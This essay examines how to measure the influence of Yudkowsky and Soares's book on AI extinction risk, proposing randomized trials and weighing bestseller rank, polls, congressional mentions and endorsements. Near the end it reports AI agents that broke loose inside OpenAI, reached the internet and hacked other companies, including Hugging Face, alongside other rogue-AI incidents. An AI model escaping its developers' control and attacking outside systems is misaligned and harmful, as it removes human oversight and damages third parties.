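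*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a small experiment on LessWrong, used an invented crisis, which makes it a little more like Sable. Forty-two people estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China, about half of them after imagining that they were the American president and had learned of a Chinese breakthrough in AI. With about 21 people in each group, a difference would have to be roughly 0.6 standard deviations to stand out from chance. Stories usually have an advantage over plain messages several times smaller than that, so the "may" in the title is appropriate.

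### A trial of the parables

A better experiment would take one of the book's claims and present it in different ways. The claim of chapter 4 would be a good choice, that companies can't reliably choose what their AIs will want. Researchers would randomly assign people to one of five texts, each about 800 words long and equally easy to read:

- The parable of the two aliens, ending with a sentence that states the claim.
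- The same reasoning in plain prose, with no story.
- A summary of evidence from real AI systems, including evidence against the claim.
- A shorter version of the parable followed by a short explanation, as in the book.
- An article about something else.

The first two texts would differ only in form, so comparing them would show what the parable itself contributes. The third would show whether critics such as Barnett and colleagues are right that evidence would serve readers better.

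Participants should explain the claim in their own words before saying whether they believe it, because a text can make people agree with a claim they have misunderstood. Graders who didn't know which text each person had read would score the explanations. They could look for mistakes that readers of the book have made, such as thinking that the AI must have a single goal. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) included a similar writing task to see whether people who had read human-like descriptions of AI would start to describe it that way themselves.

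Participants would also name a discovery that would make the claim less likely. Someone who had followed the argument might cite evidence that AIs keep the goals their makers intended even as they become much more capable, while someone who had only enjoyed the story might have no answer.

The questions about belief should distinguish the book's conditional claim from its forecast by asking how likely extinction is if someone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, and also how likely it is overall. Researchers could also offer to forward a message to each participant's representative and count how many people accept, since it is easy to say you would act.

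A month later, everyone would answer again. They would read a strong objection, for example that a child's upbringing resembles AI training more closely than evolution does, and answer once more. If the people who read the parable had been as convinced as the others but worse at explaining why, and dropped the belief after reading the objection, the parable would have produced agreement without much understanding. If they explained the claim better and could say which part of it the objection challenged, the book's method would look much better than its critics allow.

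The researchers would need about 800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.14. About a third of Alexander's participants didn't return after a month, so the trial should start with around 6,200 people. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than that across their three experiments.

The researchers should also let some participants stop and read something else, and record where they stopped. Parables may work mainly by keeping people reading, and a trial that required everyone to finish would not detect that.

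Even this trial would test only 800 words. To test the whole book, researchers could offer free copies, send them immediately to a randomly chosen half of the people who asked, and send the rest three months later. They would survey both groups just before the second half got their copies. If the book had an effect of 0.24, the average for films, television and radio, about 270 people in each group would be enough to detect it. The researchers would have to count everyone who received a copy, including those who never finished it, because people who dislike a book tend to stop reading, and counting only those who finished would make the book look more persuasive than it was.

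## Did the book reach the public and policymakers?

In May 2025, Soares told LessWrong readers that, according to the book's publishers, 10,000 preorders would give it a good chance of making the bestseller list, depending on the competition, and 20,000 would be a big deal. Preorders count toward first-week sales, which determine a book's ranking. Early preorders also lead the publisher to print more copies, and shops with more copies display them more prominently. Soares said that orders placed before the printings in mid-June and mid-July would help most.

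The book ranked seventh on the *New York Times* bestseller list for combined print and e-book nonfiction and eighth for hardcover nonfiction, according to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, a LessWrong post from the time. At the end of 2025, MIRI told its donors about the seventh place but gave no sales figure. Sales can't be calculated from a rank, because the rank depends on how other books sold that week. One commenter under the post had noticed that the book had few Amazon reviews and asked what a place on the list implied about copies sold. A place on the list is consistent with 10,000 preorders but doesn't prove that the book had that many.

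The rank is also weaker evidence of public interest than usual. MIRI (2026) told supporters in March that without their help "we might never have gotten on" the list. Many of those supporters already agreed with the book, and a preorder campaign moves purchases that might have been spread over months into a single week. The campaign had a sensible purpose, since shops pay attention to the list and a high rank helps a book reach people who aren't already supporters. Sales in later months would be a better measure of how many of those people bought it.

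### Translations and videos

By June 2026, the book was available in Spanish, Italian, Bulgarian, Dutch, Korean, Portuguese and Japanese, according to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), and MIRI expected German and Mandarin editions later that year. MIRI calls a global audience a first step toward the political will for international coordination. The Mandarin edition is probably the most important for that purpose, because a halt would need China's agreement.

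Many more people have probably heard the argument in interviews than read it in the book. In December 2025, MIRI said that millions had viewed appearances by one or both authors, including those on *The Ezra Klein Show* and Sam Harris's podcast, *Making Sense*. That figure is hard to interpret because it may count a person who watches three interviews three times, and may count a viewer who leaves after a minute the same as one who stays for two hours.

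Others have adapted parts of the book into videos. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to work on global problems, made the video version of the Sable story, *The AI book that's freaking out national security advisors*. The companion page, *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, links to several critiques, including the one by Barnett and colleagues, so viewers can find the opposing case more easily than readers of the printed book can. The YouTube channel Rational Animations made a video inspired by chapter 10, on why alignment is so difficult. MIRI promoted both videos in its newsletters but gave no audience figures.

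Yudkowsky appears in *The AI Doc*, a documentary about AI that opened in March 2026 and isn't an adaptation of the book. The filmmakers told MIRI that it had sold about 80,000 tickets in ten days, and that this was more than the average documentary earns in its whole run. Even so, 80,000 people are about 0.03% of American adults, which shows that a book or film can do very well for its medium and still reach a tiny share of the public.

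### What an opinion poll could detect

A book's effect on its readers is almost always too small for a national poll to detect, so comparing polls that asked the same question before and after September 2025 is unlikely to show this book's effect.

Suppose a pollster asked 1,000 American adults just before publication whether AI might cause human extinction, and another 1,000 just after. If about half said yes, chance alone would often move the result by two points, and only a change of more than about 4.4 points would clearly stand out. The United States has roughly 270 million adults. If 200,000 of them read the book and half of those changed their answer, the national figure would move by 0.04 points. To move it by 4.4 points through readers alone, the book would have to change the minds of nearly 12 million people.

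A typical poll would be unlikely to detect the effect of an interview about the book. If five million adults watched one and a tenth of them changed their answer, the poll result would move by about 0.2 percentage points. The pollster would need around a million people in each poll to have a good chance of detecting that change.

Flat polls would not show that the book had failed. A rise of five or ten points would be a real change, but too large to come from readers and viewers alone. It would mean the idea had spread through news and conversation, or that something had happened to make people worry. The book might have started some of those conversations, but the poll couldn't show how many.

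The wording of a poll question matters too. Many people who tell a pollster that AI worries them are thinking of their jobs, and Soares has said that he is "not really an AI job apocalypse guy", so a rise in general worry about AI would be weak evidence that his argument had spread. The dates matter even more, because a year of startling AI news would fall between a poll in summer 2025 and one in autumn 2026. Monthly polls would be more useful, since a change in the weeks after publication would have fewer other explanations.

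A pollster could also survey the same people twice and record who read the book in between. That would avoid the problem of scale, but people who chose to read a book with this title may already have been growing more worried.

### On display in Congress

In January 2026, Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, held up the book at a congressional hearing and recommended it. He said that AI companies were not really focused on the issue it raised and that the title told it all. Because the title states the book's conclusion, Sherman could convey it by showing the cover, even though a hearing leaves little time for an argument with four premises.

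The book gave Sherman a source to cite, but he had held similar views long before it was published. In a 2007 speech, he called engineered intelligence "more explosive than even the spread of nuclear weapons" and described what amounts to an intelligence explosion. He also argued that a malevolent computer would not stay stuck in its box, because some humans would "sell hands to the Beelzebub, in return for a good stock tip". Chapter 6 of the book, published eighteen years later, makes an argument close to this one.

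In late February, Sherman announced that he was pushing legislation because the country was spending trillions to make AI more powerful and almost nothing to keep it controllable. According to MIRI, the full announcement refers to the book. MIRI welcomed the bill but said that international coordination was necessary. The reference is stronger evidence than someone holding up a copy, since it connects the book to a proposed law, but it doesn't show that Sherman would have proposed anything different without the book.

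Yudkowsky and Soares are more likely to have directly influenced Senator Bernie Sanders. They and other researchers briefed him on superintelligence, and he released a video of the meeting, part of which went viral. On April 30, 2026, he hosted an online forum on the existential threat of AI and the need for international cooperation. There he asked why countries had not regulated AI by treaty, as they had nuclear weapons. A treaty is much closer to the remedy Yudkowsky and Soares propose than a domestic bill is. But Sanders had heard from several researchers and quoted many experts, so it isn't clear how much of this came from Yudkowsky and Soares, or from their book rather than the meeting.

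At the same forum, more than seven months after the book's publication, Sanders said of the Senate that "there has been no serious discussion about this existential threat". He had every reason to mention any progress.

MIRI reported in December that several members of Congress said the book had a valuable impact on their thinking. MIRI didn't name them, and politicians tend to be polite to authors about their books. MIRI added that it "remains to be seen how much this translates into action".

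Showing that the book changed a vote would require a recorded vote on a relevant measure and evidence of how the member would otherwise have voted, such as an earlier statement taking the other side. The hearing, announcement, briefing and forum involved no votes, but they show that the book and its authors got attention from two members who were willing to talk about the danger in public.

### Endorsements from people who used to be in office

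The *Media Kit* on the book's website quotes officials who had all left the posts it lists, among them Suzanne Spaulding, a former under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, and R.P. Eddy, a former director at the National Security Council. They can't pass laws, though people in government may listen to them. Their support for the thesis varies. Jon Wolfsthal calls the case compelling, while Spaulding says that readers don't have to agree with the book's predictions or prescriptions to find it thought-provoking.

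These endorsements helped others who were trying to get governments to listen. In *Today might be my last birthday*, an advocate of a halt to superintelligence lists them among the things that make it much easier to get officials' attention. The others include a statement on extinction risk signed by hundreds of scientists, and warnings from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer. Used this way, the book is a credential that can impress officials who haven't read it.

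The endorsements also surprised some people on the authors' own side. *New endorsements for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes the writer's earlier impression that far fewer people would publicly back such a blunt title than privately believed in the danger. The writer still thought this was true, but perhaps "much less true than I had originally thought". MIRI wrote the book partly because people were afraid of looking silly. If so many people were willing to endorse it before publication, that fear may have been weaker than MIRI supposed, or people may just have needed to be asked.

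### The authors' anniversary post

On September 16, 2026, Yudkowsky and Soares marked the book's first anniversary with a LessWrong post, written with Duncan Sabien, and MIRI gave away 1,000 e-books. Yudkowsky and Soares introduce the book as an "instant bestseller", praised by people as different as Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and Yoshua Bengio, and mention Sherman's gesture in Congress. The introduction is their own account of their success, and everything in it is a sign of attention.

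When they turn to the past year, they write about AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. They describe agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in May, got onto the internet and were hacking other companies by July. To the authors, these events are part of the story of how the book has aged. For anyone trying to measure the book's influence, they are a rival explanation for the public's concern, and there were several others:

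| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | Publication of the book |
| January 2026 | Sherman holds it up at a hearing |
| March 2026 | Anthropic's Mythos model shows hacking ability that the authors compare to a nation-state's; *The AI Doc* opens |
| June 2026 | President Trump's order on voluntary AI testing; a draft of the Great American AI Act; Anthropic supports having the option of a pause |
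| July 2026 | A swarm of OpenAI agents hacks the AI platform Hugging Face |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic and warns that AI could kill everyone |

Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes the June events. A company's support for the option of a pause, or an order from the president, could easily do more than a book to make a legislator take the subject seriously.

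### Who gets the credit

Gioino (2026), in the *Fortune* article *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, says Soares's warnings began reaching a wider audience with Coxon's resignation, a year after the book was published. MIRI gives a similar account on its website, where it announced that "the global conversation on AI has begun" and linked this to Coxon, to calls for a slowdown from AI company heads and more than a thousand employees, and to a series of incidents with rogue AI.

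People have disagreed about how widely extinction from AI was being discussed. In December 2025, MIRI said that mainstream coverage of the AI industry now routinely mentioned rogue superintelligence. But in 2026, a host introducing Soares in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* told listeners that "we just stopped talking about the end of the world". Both claims are impressions, and a monthly count of news articles that mention the danger would show which is closer to the truth.

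At least one reader is sure that events did more than the book. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the writer recalls being "distinctly underwhelmed" by the book. In 2022, the same reader had found an earlier essay by Yudkowsky intellectually convincing, but the danger did not feel real until the agents of 2026. The earlier reading may have prepared this person to see the swarm as a warning, when someone else might have seen only a strange computer crime.

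If that happens often, there may be no single answer to how much of the concern is due to the book. Suppose 30% of people would be worried with neither the book nor the incidents, 32% with the book alone, 40% with the incidents alone, and 50% with both. The book then adds two points in a year without incidents and ten points in a year with them. Both answers are correct, because in this example the book raises concern mostly by helping people make sense of the news.

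The news also gave the authors opportunities to make their case. In September 2026, the news site Zeteo published Soares's *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (2026) as the first of two opposing essays. Its editor explained that the essay was prompted by several AI researchers and executives voicing fears of extinction in the previous week, but introduced Soares as the co-author of a bestseller. The line under the headline misstated the book's title as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Will Die*, though the meaning was the same.

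The book may have influenced people inside the AI companies in ways that polls and hearings would not show. Soares said that Coxon contacted him a day or two before resigning, and that he suggested Coxon organize coworkers instead. Coxon quit anyway, and Gioino quotes Soares as being "super glad that he ignored my advice".
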